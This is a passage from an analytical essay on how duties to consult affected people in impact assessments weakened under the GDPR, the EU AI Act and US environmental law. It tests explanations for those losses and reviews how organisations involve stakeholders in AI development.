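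The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the template, drafted it with help from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which has no element on consultation. The final version could still ask deployers whether they involved affected groups, and whom. That question could not create a duty to consult, but deployers will have to submit the completed form to the regulator, so an answer of "nobody" would at least be on record. The GDPR does not guarantee such a record for a DPIA.

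Other guidance can encourage consultation. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an ethics note for researchers seeking EU funding, gives participation its own section in the recommended method. The note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations.

The Commission is also recruiting organisations to try out the draft form on their own systems. It promised to balance participants by sector, size and member state if too many applied. The call was open only to deployers that will have to carry out a FRIA, so the trial will test whether the form works for those who fill it in. It will not test whether welfare recipients would recognise the risks the form records, though they or their representatives can raise this in the public consultation.

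## Where the duty became binding: environmental impact assessment

In environmental law, the duty to consult was weak at first and grew stronger. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, did not require anyone to ask the public for its views. Federal regulations added that requirement in 1978, and the courts enforced it. European law introduced a modest consultation clause in 1985 and strengthened it in 2003 and 2014. The White House withdrew the US regulations in 2025, which removed much of the American duty.

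### How public comment became compulsory in the United States

NEPA's original text required a federal agency to write a "detailed statement" (the EIS) before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The responsible official had to obtain comments from other federal agencies with relevant expertise. Members of the public could read the finished statement, but the Act gave them no right to comment on it.

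The first instruction to involve the public in NEPA reviews, Nixon's executive order of March 1970, told agencies to hold public hearings "whenever appropriate", almost the same qualifier as in the GDPR's consultation clause. Many early environmental impact statements were also thin. According to *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), state highway departments drafted 423 of them in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages long.

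Members of Congress had not discussed whether citizens could sue over a poor environmental impact statement. In 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided they could, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. From then on, an agency that ignored NEPA risked having its approval of a project suspended until it repaired the statement.

In 1977 President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that NEPA had created, to write regulations that every agency had to follow. He wanted environmental impact statements to be shorter and more useful to the public. The 1978 regulations required agencies to begin with scoping, an open process for deciding which issues a statement should cover. Agencies then had to publish a draft and allow at least 45 days for comments. In the final version they had to respond to the comments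 by changing the proposal or analysis, or explain why a comment did not justify a change.

### From notice to decision

For example, in 2020 seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, to approve an 88-mile line for carrying crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. For a proposal like this, an agency normally starts by publishing a notice that it intends to prepare an environmental impact statement and inviting comments on what to study. It then drafts the statement, comparing the proposal with alternatives that include doing nothing.

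The Board published its draft in October 2020, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. The final EIS followed in August 2021 and ran to more than 3,600 pages. That December the Board approved the line, concluding that the economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the appeals court in Washington threw out the EIS and the approval. The Supreme Court recounts this history in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

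The Board was free to approve the railway despite the harm it had found. NEPA regulates how an agency reaches a decision but leaves the decision to the agency, so commenters could require the Board to answer their comments but not to choose a different route.

The full procedure also covers few projects. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) cites official estimates that about 95% of NEPA reviews are categorical exclusions, which cover types of action that normally do little harm. Nearly 5% are shorter environmental assessments, and fewer than 1% are full statements. For the shorter assessments, the 1978 rules required only "diligent efforts" to involve the public, and the Interior Department's 2008 rules required public involvement "to the extent practicable". Even in its strongest period, American law firmly required public involvement for the largest projects but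 not for many others.

### Europe's directive and the treaty beneath it

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive dates from 1985. A directive sets requirements that each member state must write into its own law. The first version required states to give the public concerned a chance to express an opinion before a project began, but it set no minimum period and did not call for a reply.

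The Aarhus Convention prompted the stronger version of the duty. European countries negotiated this treaty through a UN commission and signed it in Denmark in 1998. It covers environmental information, public participation and access to courts. Article 6 applies to decisions on projects such as large power stations and waste plants. The authority must notify the public concerned early, give them the relevant documents and let them submit any comments they consider relevant. People must be able to take part "when all options are open". The authority must then take due account of the outcome of the participation and publish its decision with reasons.

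The EU amended its directive in 2003 to match. Article 6 now requires early and effective opportunities to comment, and a 2014 amendment set a minimum of 30 days for comments on the environmental report. Article 8 requires the authority to take the results duly into account when it decides whether to allow the project. When it announces its decision, it must also summarise the consultation results and explain how it dealt with them.

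The European sequence differs from the American one. The developer writes the environmental report and submits it with the application. The authority publishes the report, collects comments and then decides. There is usually no second version of the report, so the authority responds to the public in its decision.

The directive defines the public concerned as people who are affected or likely to be affected by a decision, or who have an interest in it, and it counts environmental organisations as having an interest. This definition is much wider than the GDPR clause, which covers only data subjects. These people and groups can challenge a decision in their national courts, in a procedure that must not be prohibitively expensive. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Swedish law that let environmental associations appeal only if they had at least 2,000 members.

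The directive lists some projects that always need an assessment, but for many smaller ones member states decide, by threshold or case by case, whether to require one. If an authority decides that a pig farm needs no assessment, the directive's consultation duty does not apply to it.

| Rule | Must the authority consult the public? | Must it answer? | Must it publish? | Can an outsider enforce the duty? |
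|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA's original text | No, only other agencies | No | The final statement | There was no public duty to enforce |
| US regulations of 1978, for a full EIS | Yes, on the scope and on the draft | Yes, in the final EIS | Yes, the draft and the final EIS | Yes, in federal court |
| Aarhus Convention | Yes, while all options are open | It must take due account of the outcome and give reasons | Yes, the decision and reasons | Yes, in national courts |
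| EIA Directive today | Yes, for at least 30 days | Yes, in the decision | Yes, including how it dealt with the comments | Yes, in national courts |

### What differs from data and AI rules

A power station needs permission, and the authority can refuse it if the developer has not completed the environmental impact assessment procedure. An organisation that has completed a data protection impact assessment can usually start processing personal data without anyone's permission, and deployers under the EU AI Act will not have to wait for the regulator to approve their fundamental rights impact assessment.

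A building project also has a location, so the authority can post a notice at the site. People who live nearby can see that the project concerns them, and they may already know one another. Rotterdam's welfare recipients were scattered across the city and had no idea how their scores were produced. The difference is one of degree, since Amsterdam had a standing council of benefit recipients, and pollution can harm people hundreds of miles from its source.

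In Europe, the authority that collects the comments is often separate from the developer. Where one public body has both roles, the directive requires it to keep them apart internally. Under the GDPR, the organisation that consults also judges the replies. American practice is closer to the GDPR, because federal agencies write the impact statements for their own projects and private applicants can prepare theirs under an agency's supervision.

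Another difference is that EU lawmakers could not delete public comment from the EIA Directive without putting the EU in breach of the Aarhus Convention, while the GDPR's negotiators had no comparable treaty on consulting people about their data. The Council of Europe's AI convention came after the AI Act, and its consultation clause is weak. The United States never joined the Aarhus Convention.

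### How the American duty came undone

The American duty was vulnerable because the 1978 regulations depended on Carter's order. In 1989 CEQ's chairman, Alan Hill, asked Congress to give the council rule-making power by statute, because rules that rest on an executive order are "always subject to challenge". Congress did not do so.

In 2023 Congress wrote public comment into NEPA for the first time, but only at the point when an agency announces that it intends to prepare an EIS. The agency must then invite comments on alternatives, effects and relevant information. The same amendments set a deadline of two years for an EIS and one year for a shorter assessment.

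On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order as part of a drive to speed up energy projects. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) concluded that it could no longer bind other agencies and withdrew its regulations that April. CEQ's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure* (2026) quotes a more political statement by CEQ's chairman, Katherine Scarlett: "NEPA's regulatory reign of terror has ended."

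CEQ had invited comments on the withdrawal and received about 108,000, most of them form letters. Many commenters warned that public participation would suffer. CEQ replied that this harm was speculative because agencies could keep their existing procedures. It also said it had no legal discretion to keep the rules, which would mean that no comment on their merits could have changed the result.

The remaining requirements vary by agency. CEQ's template for new procedures makes public comment on a draft EIS optional, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond compares several agencies' responses in a table, *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025).

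| Agency | Public comment on a draft EIS |
|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (gas pipelines and other energy projects) | Required, typically for 45 days |
| Federal highway, rail and transit agencies | Required for road projects; some other transport agencies must also allow it under separate laws |
| Department of the Interior (public lands) | Optional |
| Department of Energy | Optional |
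| Army Corps of Engineers | Optional |

Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Issue New NEPA Procedures in Response to Executive Order 14154* notes that the Energy Regulatory Commission is an exception among agencies. Under Interior's 2025 procedures, its bureaus had to get comments on a draft from the permit applicant but could choose whether to ask the public.

The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect in February, defends the change by arguing that it follows what Congress wrote and that a compulsory comment period on every draft could conflict with the new deadlines. Interior also relies on Nixon's 1970 order, which opponents had cited against the change, because Nixon had asked for hearings only "whenever appropriate". Interior agrees that public comment can improve decisions and notes that its bureaus have continued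 to invite comments voluntarily, for example on a timber project in Oregon and a road in Yellowstone.

Interior also describes the notice stage as the best time to gather facts from people who live on or near the land. That is reasonable if consultation exists to find harms, since a rancher can tell the agency about a spring missing from its maps. But the agency has not yet done its analysis, so the rancher cannot point out errors in the finished study. If people have a right to be heard on the decision, one chance to comment before the agency has described the consequences is a weak way of honouring it.

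Measured by the four tests, NEPA's text now requires an agency to consult once and to make the final statement available, but not to answer the comments. Interior also moved most of its procedures from regulations into a handbook that it can change more quickly, despite objections that a handbook is harder to enforce. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* reported that by August 2026 most agencies' new procedures followed CEQ's template, including its limits on public comment. The process is not finished, as the Environmental Protection Agency proposed what it called "minor changes" to its own procedures in June (Guillén 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*).

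### The Supreme Court and the Utah railway

The Supreme Court weakened outside enforcement of NEPA in May 2025, when it reversed the ruling against the Utah railway. The vote was 8–0, although three justices agreed only with the result. The majority told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail a statement needs and which effects it should examine.

The Court also held that the Board did not have to study the extra oil drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, because these were separate projects that it did not regulate. This affects who can use the procedure, since the Board can license the railway without analysing how the additional oil may harm people living beside a refinery in Louisiana.

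A deficient environmental impact statement no longer necessarily voids an approval. The court needs some reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project if it had done the work properly, so an agency already set on approving a project has less to fear from a lawsuit. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice similarly allowed national courts to uphold a decision despite a procedural defect if the outcome would have been the same without it, but they cannot require the person suing to prove that the defect mattered.

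The case was about the contents of an environmental impact statement, and the Board had held its comment period, so courts can presumably still act against an agency that skips the comment stage Congress required in 2023. The ruling matters more for commenters who get inadequate answers, because agencies now have more latitude to decide that a brief answer is enough.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

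Britain removed a different part of the procedure, the consultation before a developer applies for permission. The Planning Act 2008 required developers of major infrastructure in England and Wales, such as power stations and large wind farms, to consult local people, take account of their responses and submit a report on them. The Planning Inspectorate could refuse to accept an application if the consultation had been inadequate. The government announced in April 2025 that it would abolish this duty, and the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which became law that December, does so.

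Ministers said the average time developers spent before applying had risen from 14 months in 2013 to 27 months in 2021. They expected the change to save up to a year per project and more than £1 billion over the parliament. They also argued that the duty served communities badly, because developers produced long technical documents to protect themselves from legal challenge and wore people out with repeated consultations.

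People can still register their views once the inspectorate has accepted an application, and inspectors examine those views before a minister decides. By then the developer has usually settled much of the design. Britain remains a party to the Aarhus Convention, but the treaty does little to protect early consultation by developers. Under Article 6(5), states only "should, where appropriate, encourage" applicants to talk to the public before applying.

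The EU has tried to shorten the procedure while keeping the duty to consult. Under a 2023 law, governments can designate areas where renewable energy projects usually need no individual environmental assessment, but they must first assess the plan for the whole area and consult the public on it. By the time a company proposes turbines nearby, people who ignored the plan may have missed their chance to comment.

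In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments more generally, with time limits, single points of contact and digital procedures. It presented this as a way to cut administrative costs and help Europe build energy and industrial projects faster. The proposal needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become binding. It would shorten and combine steps, but the Aarhus Convention still obliges the EU to let the public take part.

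### The case against the duty

Critics accept that agencies should study environmental harm, but they object that procedure has become a means of stopping projects. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, argue that some lower courts turned a purely procedural law into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". The Utah railway's delay supports their argument. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled more than three years later.

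Full statements are slow and can be expensive. Ruple and Race cite government figures for 2010 to 2017 in which the median EIS took 3.6 years and a quarter took more than six. One estimate of the typical cost is $250,000 to $2 million. The median fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024, before CEQ withdrew its rules. This suggests that agencies could work faster while still taking comments on drafts. Interior disputes this inference. Agencies finished 232 statements in the later period, against 621 in the earlier one, so each may have received more staff time. The 2.4-year median is also still over the legal deadline.

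Two studies of NEPA litigation found very different rates. Ruple and Race examined 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and found that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018 and found that 28% faced lawsuits before construction, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and half the pipelines.

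Both findings can be right, because they count different things. The figure of one in 450 covers some 51,000 reviews a year, almost all of them for minor actions that few people would bother to contest. It shows that NEPA does not burden the courts or most federal work. The 28% figure is the better guide for someone planning a pipeline or a solar farm, although it covers only two sectors, both prone to disputes. Neither figure includes the work agencies do to avoid being sued, such as writing 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railway.

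Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of the burden of consultation. Most of the litigated projects in Bennon and Wilson's data faced a NEPA claim, but such a claim can concern any part of the analysis. The Utah case, for example, was about the Board's decision not to study oil drilling and refining in full. Consultation still contributes to litigation, because courts generally refuse to hear objections that nobody raised with the agency first. A well-advised opponent therefore uses the comment period to prepare a case.

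Faster reviews may not reduce lawsuits. Ruple and Race found more legal challenges at agencies that spent less time on their impact statements, and for that reason they advised against strict deadlines and page limits. This is a correlation, and agencies with quicker reviews may also handle more contentious projects. In Bennon and Wilson's data, the energy sectors with more private money had shorter permit times and more litigation than transport.

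The 45-day comment period takes up only about 5% of a 2.4-year review. Most of the delay comes from answering the comments and making the answers strong enough to survive in court. The Board took ten months to get from its draft to its final statement. A government could save much of that time by dropping the duty to respond or the right to sue, but these kept an agency from collecting comments and ignoring them. Whether the time saved is worth losing those protections depends partly on how often comments change the final statement, which figures on delay and litigation don't measure.

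## Explanations for the loss, tested against the three records

Lawmakers complained about cost and delay in all three fields, but the outcomes differed. The duty to consult survived with a qualifier in the GDPR, became a suggestion in a recital of the AI Act, and was enforced for decades in environmental law before the United States withdrew much of its version. A good explanation has to account for the survival as well as the losses. This section tests six explanations, each of which implies something that should appear in the drafting records if it is right.

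### Costs for a few, benefits for many

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. People who will benefit whether or not they help have a reason to leave the work to others. Roughly, lobbying is worthwhile for a member only if F × V is greater than C, where V is the law's value to the whole group, F is the member's share of that value, and C is the member's cost of lobbying.

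Suppose a duty to consult is worth €3 million in total to a city's 30,000 benefit recipients. Each gains €100, so none has a financial reason to spend €500 worth of time campaigning for it. If the duty would also cost ten software suppliers €3 million in total, each would lose €300,000 and could sensibly pay a lobbyist €50,000 to oppose it, even if the other nine paid nothing.

On this theory, a duty should weaken where its costs fall on a few organised firms or agencies and the people it protects are scattered. Those firms or agencies should also have lobbied against it. Environmental law fits the first part fairly well. A planned quarry has few neighbours, each of whom may lose a lot, and national environmental groups employ staff who can follow a draft law. Benefit recipients and credit applicants rarely have either advantage. But highway departments, pipeline companies and railways were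 also well organised, and the American duty still lasted from 1978 to 2025.

Evidence of lobbying against the clauses is thin. BusinessEurope's 2015 paper on the GDPR did not address the duty to seek people's views. Parliament deleted that duty, while the national governments, whose tax and welfare offices would have had to comply, kept it. The November 2023 negotiating draft of the AI Act removed consultation of workers along with that of everyone else, although trade unions are among the best-organised interests in Europe. Olson's theory is probably better at explaining why so few people were watching these clauses than at explaining who cut them.

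### Late bargains

A consultation duty can also disappear with little opposition, because negotiators with hundreds of open points hold out for the ones they care about and concede the rest. If this is what happened, only one side should have asked for the clause, it should appear in one institution's public position but not in the final text, and nobody should have fully explained its removal.

The AI Act fits this explanation closely, apart from the presidency's brief remark about burden. The GDPR doesn't, because Parliament removed the clause before the closed talks began, and the talks restored it with a qualifier. Closed talks did not weaken the environmental duty in 2014 either, since they produced the EU's 30-day minimum for comments. The American withdrawal took place in public, with some 108,000 comments on file before it became final.

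Closed bargaining therefore explains when the consultation clause disappeared from the AI Act, but not why negotiators thought they would lose little by dropping it.

### An option within risk management

Kaminski and Malgieri attribute the softness of these duties to the type of law that contains them. Laws on data and AI mostly don't set detailed limits on what a system may do. They require an organisation to identify and reduce risks, and let it judge how much reduction is enough. Lawmakers present consultation as one method of reducing risk, so an organisation that can choose its methods can leave consultation out. This explains the phrases "may involve", "to the extent possible" and "where appropriate".

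If they are right, rules would make consultation optional where it serves as a risk tool, and word it more firmly where it is part of a decision that people have a right to take part in. Recent texts mostly fit this pattern. Kaminski and Malgieri compared drafts of NIST's voluntary AI framework and found that an earlier draft asked organisations to use feedback from external stakeholders about effects on individuals and society, while the final version asks only for feedback from people outside the team. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, but mentions involving affected groups only in a recital, qualified by "where appropriate".

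But risk-based laws can contain firm duties. The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR and Parliament's version of the AI Act both used "shall" in a clause about impact assessments. Washington State and Colorado have enacted such duties. A state agency there that wants to use facial recognition must write an accountability report, take public comments and hold at least three community consultation meetings.

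The explanation best accounts for where negotiators end up once somebody objects to a firm duty. In a law built on the organisation's own judgement of risk, "where appropriate" looks consistent with the rest of the text, and few readers would notice that it had removed anything.

### The difficulty of drafting

A consultation clause must specify who is affected, who can speak for them and when the organisation has consulted enough. If drafters dropped the duty because they could not answer these questions, objections should be about definitions, and the duty should be dropped most often where affected people are hard to find.

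The Czech and French governments did call the GDPR clause impractical. Representation is also a real problem. Kaminski and Malgieri found that almost none of the laws they examined state what it means to represent a community. For police advisory boards, Phoenix created twelve boards for different demographic groups, while San Francisco chose members by police district. Either method can treat one person as speaking for thousands who disagree with each other.

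Other lawmakers have nevertheless written workable definitions. The EU's environmental directive defines "the public concerned". Colorado's facial recognition law borrows its definition of "disproportionately impacted" communities from environmental justice policy. An area qualifies if more than 40% of its households have low incomes, belong to a minority or spend over 30% of their income on housing, and state agencies can add others. Parliament's AI Act clause set a six-week period to settle when a deployer had done enough.

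Affected people should, if anything, be easier to identify under data law than in highway planning, because a city knows the name and address of every benefit recipient it scores, while a highway agency has to guess who will hear the traffic. The exceptions are people whose data an organisation holds without having had any direct contact with them, such as a DNA customer's relatives. Drafting difficulties can explain why a clause is vague, but not why the AI Act's negotiators deleted one that was fairly precise.

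### Secrecy and security

Consulting people means telling them something about the plan, which could help competitors or fraudsters. If this concern explains the loss, we would expect the rules to include exceptions for sensitive matters and to set the weakest consultation duties in policing and border control.

The GDPR clause already had limits to protect commercial secrets and security before "where appropriate" was added, and the stated reason for the cut in the AI Act was burden. Environmental law has handled secrecy with exemptions. Under both the Aarhus Convention and the EU directive, a government can exempt a defence project if public participation would harm its purpose. Some of the firmest rules on technology, in Seattle and Oakland, apply to police surveillance, where the case for secrecy is unusually strong.

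### Doubts about consultation itself

Some people oppose a duty to consult because they doubt it works well. It may overwhelm small organisations, wear out the people consulted, or give influence to well-funded groups that claim to speak for others. Kaminski and Malgieri, who favour stronger duties, accept that these are all risks.

Lawmakers acting on such doubts would probably narrow the duty, for example by exempting small firms, combining overlapping consultations or paying poorer groups to take part. The European Parliament did exempt small and medium-sized firms in its AI Act text, and Kaminski and Malgieri link this to the fear that compulsory participation would keep small companies out of the market. But the final law went further and dropped the duty for welfare offices too. British ministers argued that repeated consultation was exhausting communities, and then abolished the pre-application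 duty for every major project.

Fatigue can also be a reason to strengthen the duty to consult, since a weaker duty would make the fatigue worse. In Kaminski and Malgieri's account, people tire of consultation largely because they see that their answers change nothing.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data protection | AI Act | Environmental law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs for a few | Weak duty where opponents are organised and affected people are scattered | Partly fits, but little sign of lobbying on the clause | Partly fits, but unions lost their right too | Partly fits, as neighbours and campaigners are organised, but so were opponents |
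| Late bargains | Clause vanishes in closed talks | No, the talks restored it with a qualifier | Yes | No, the EU duty grew in such talks and the US cut was public |
| Risk management | Optional wording where consultation is a risk tool | Yes in the final text, no in two earlier drafts | Yes in the final text, no in Parliament's | Yes, the duty belonged to a project decision and was firm |
| Hard drafting | Objections about definitions | Partly, two governments called it impractical | No, the stated objection was burden | No, lawmakers defined the public concerned |
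| Secrecy | Exceptions for sensitive matters | Exceptions there from the start, so they explain no later change | Little sign | Exceptions for defence, duty kept |
| Doubts about consultation | A narrower duty | Little sign | Parliament narrowed it, the final law dropped it | Britain cited fatigue but abolished a whole stage |

The Aarhus Convention explains the survival of the environmental duty better than any of the six explanations. The EU and Britain, which are bound by it, kept public comment on applications, while the United States, which never joined, dropped much of its duty. The treaty can't account for everything, since American regulations and courts upheld the duty for 47 years without one. But the contrast suggests that a duty lasts longer when those who want to remove it cannot do so alone.

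### Binding local rules in Seattle and Oakland

Lawmakers in two American cities have passed and kept firm rules on technology. In Seattle, a city department must hold public meetings and get the council's approval before it acquires surveillance technology. Since 2018, a Community Surveillance Working Group has advised on police use of the technology. It writes an assessment of each request, covering privacy, civil liberties and possible effects on communities of colour and other marginalised groups. At least five of its seven members must represent organisations that protect groups with a history of disproportionate surveillance.

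Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of protests against a planned surveillance network that would have included cameras in schools and public housing. At least six of its nine members must live in the city, although the by-laws steer the mayor towards appointing lawyers, auditors, engineers and people with police experience. The commission has reviewed facial recognition, licence-plate readers and devices that locate mobile phones. Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance also requires council approval, and people can sue if the city breaks it.

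These rules do well on the tests of whether a city must consult and, in Oakland's case, whether an outsider can enforce the duty, but they don't give the advisers a veto. Oakland's council banned city use of facial recognition in 2019 with the commission's support. Seattle's council approved police cameras and a real-time crime centre in 2024 against the working group's advice. Kaminski and Malgieri cite local reporting from 2021 in which some people doubted that Oakland's commission was working, and a national study that cast doubt on the usefulness of many police advisory boards. Such boards are often short of money and staff. This evidence doesn't show whether the rules have made surveillance in either city less harmful.

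The two cities fit Olson's theory in an unexpected way, because a visible threat to particular neighbourhoods gave scattered residents a reason to organise, and they could pressure the council members who would vote. A Rotterdam benefit recipient who did not know how the city calculated risk scores had little to organise around and no realistic way to follow a trilogue in Brussels.

### Did consultation move elsewhere?

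Alternatively, the AI Act may have moved consultation to other channels. It created an Advisory Forum, relies on technical standards that outsiders can help write, and requires employers to inform workers. A new channel would replace the lost duty to consult only if it reached roughly the same people while they could still influence the AI system that affects them.

The Forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments. The Act requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), and the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for technical standards. Members also need recognised expertise in AI. This requirement favours a digital rights lawyer over a benefit recipient, although the lawyer may work closely with recipients.

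Seven months after applications to the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025, a group of organisations and academics complained that the Forum still did not exist. Their letter, published by Statewatch as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, pointed out that the AI Office and national governments were meanwhile discussing high-risk classification and fundamental rights duties largely among themselves. The Commission appointed 174 members from more than 700 applicants on 1 June 2026, and the Forum first met on 19 June. Only 36 members, about a fifth, represent non-profit organisations, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, which has a member on the Forum, adds that the delay kept the Forum out of the discussions on the Omnibus. The Commission had also issued its main request for AI standards in 2023 and revised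 it in 2025, before the Forum existed.

On 16 November the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, and adopted its rules of procedure. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents. The Commission opened its public consultation on the FRIA template the same day, but the Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* does not list the template among the topics. The Forum can still take up the template before the consultation closes in January.

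If a provider follows an EU-approved technical standard, its AI system is presumed to comply with the law. In 2021, two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the AI standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) argued that this leaves political questions, such as how much inaccuracy is acceptable in a biometric system, to people chosen for technical knowledge. Most of the experts interviewed for it saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, an opaque process and industry dominance. The sample was small and the interviews are now more than three years old.

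Counts of who takes part differ. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the process as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. According to Euronews (2025), the group counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, about 55% in all, while 9% represented civil society. The European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

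The Commission's "more than half" combines civil society with three other groups, so it is compatible with a civil society share of 9%. The two surveys might also have classified self-employed consultants differently, one as consultants and the other as independents. Outsiders can't check this because the committee's membership list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and its working documents are confidential.

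The European Commission defends industry's strong role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the standards' main users. Each year the EU also gives about €1.37 million to a consumer organisation and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for work on standards of all kinds, not only AI. The confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Olson's theory supports this kind of subsidy for scattered interests. Anyone can also comment on a finished draft through a public enquiry. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's role, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

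Even a perfectly balanced committee could not replace the duty Parliament proposed. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which mostly concern how providers design, document and check high-risk systems. It does not cover the FRIA. A standard may specify how to measure a fraud model's accuracy, but the city still decides whether to use the model on benefit applicants.

The claim that consultation rights survived elsewhere is strongest for workers, because of older employment law. The Forum and the standards committees do add to public participation, but neither gives people a say in whether to use a particular system that will score them.

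### How Kaminski and Malgieri would strengthen the duty

Kaminski and Malgieri want participation in both general policy and decisions about individual systems, with a link between the two. Most company risk assessments stay private, so a community might object to a system during an assessment without any regulator hearing of it. The objection then can't influence later rules. They suggest sending assessment results to affected groups and letting a certain number of objections trigger closer inspection or even a recall.

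Their simplest proposal is to make consultation compulsory, starting with public bodies and higher-risk systems. If lawmakers won't go that far, they could require an organisation to explain why it consulted nobody. California's regulator included such a requirement in a November 2024 draft, and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to record which recommendations they rejected and why. Keeping such a record takes little work, but the GDPR's clause does not require one. Their most demanding proposal is a veto for affected groups, an idea drawn from the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe's work on community control of government algorithms.

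They also want public money and independent experts for participating groups, perhaps funded by fines on large technology companies or a tax on risky systems. Without this, a stronger duty could favour groups that already have staff. Finally, they would treat affected people as rights holders who can contest a system together, including after an organisation has started using it.

The two authors doubt that lawmakers would accept much of this, and the AI Act record supports them. In 2023 the presidency would not accept a six-week consultation by public bodies, so a veto is unlikely in the near future. The duty to give reasons seems more achievable because it answers the complaint about cost, and a regulator could check it by reading one paragraph.

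### What a handful of cases can show

Three records are too few to separate six explanations statistically, and they differ in too many ways at once. Environmental law has a treaty, project permits, visible sites and established campaign groups, so a comparison with the AI Act can't show which of these protected the duty to consult. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Parliament's deletion of the GDPR clause shows that Parliament doesn't always defend consultation against the governments, and Seattle's ordinance shows that a binding rule for police technology can be written.

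The cases were also chosen because a consultation clause disappeared, so they cannot show how often that happens. Kaminski and Malgieri describe their own set of laws as selective, and find that consultation in such laws is typically voluntary. This supports the claim that technology law usually leaves consultation up to the organisation, but it does not show that firmer duties tend to drop out, because many of those laws may never have had one.

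The clear examples of a loss during drafting are the GDPR and the AI Act. NIST's framework is a third, but it was never going to be binding. "Tends to" is therefore fair as a description of the EU's two main laws on data and AI, but unproven for technology rules in general. Testing the wider claim would mean listing every law since about 2010 that requires an impact assessment for a digital system, before checking what each says about consultation. Each law would then be traced through its drafts. The list would include laws for which nobody proposed a duty to consult, and laws like Colorado's where the duty passed.

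## What organisations do when consultation is optional

Most organisations that build or use AI can decide for themselves whether to consult the people it affects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares what companies do with what official guidance recommends, using 56 guidance documents, a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. Companies that involved outsiders mostly chose users, and mostly for commercial reasons.

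### Whom companies involve

The 56 documents came from 29 organisations, among them the OECD, the UN and Amnesty International. Of these, 26 recommended involving outsiders to give affected people more power over AI, and 22 to anticipate risks better. These aims roughly match the two reasons for consultation, the right to be heard and the discovery of harms.

The survey asked each respondent about one real system they had worked on, so that the answers would describe practice rather than opinion. Typical users had taken part in 58% of cases and subject experts in 23%. About 42 respondents (32%) said their system affected people who did not use it, a group that would include Rotterdam's welfare recipients. Only 11% of all respondents had involved such people, so at most 14 of the 42 had done so. Another 28% figure applies to the general public: that share of respondents said their system affected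 the public, but only 4% had involved it.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference for users, non-users or the public. This is weak evidence of no effect, because only about five respondents had involved the public at all, and a test on so few cases would miss all but a very large difference.

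The most common motives were to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%), to make the system easier to use (48%) and to meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected a say. The researchers class all four common motives as commercial, which seems slightly too narrow for "concerns", since a respondent who chose it may have been thinking of privacy or discrimination. The 28% who wanted to meet legal requirements ranked that motive second in importance among those they had chosen.

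Eight of the ten interviewees also said that most outside involvement came towards the end of development. The usual methods were trying out a prototype (42%) and usability testing (41%). None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or the people it would affect. A usability test would not have given Amsterdam's Participation Council a chance to object that the whole fraud model was disproportionate.

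Academic developers have a similar record. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software built with outside participants, and in most of them the participants had no influence over the core objectives. Commercial pressure therefore can't be the whole explanation.

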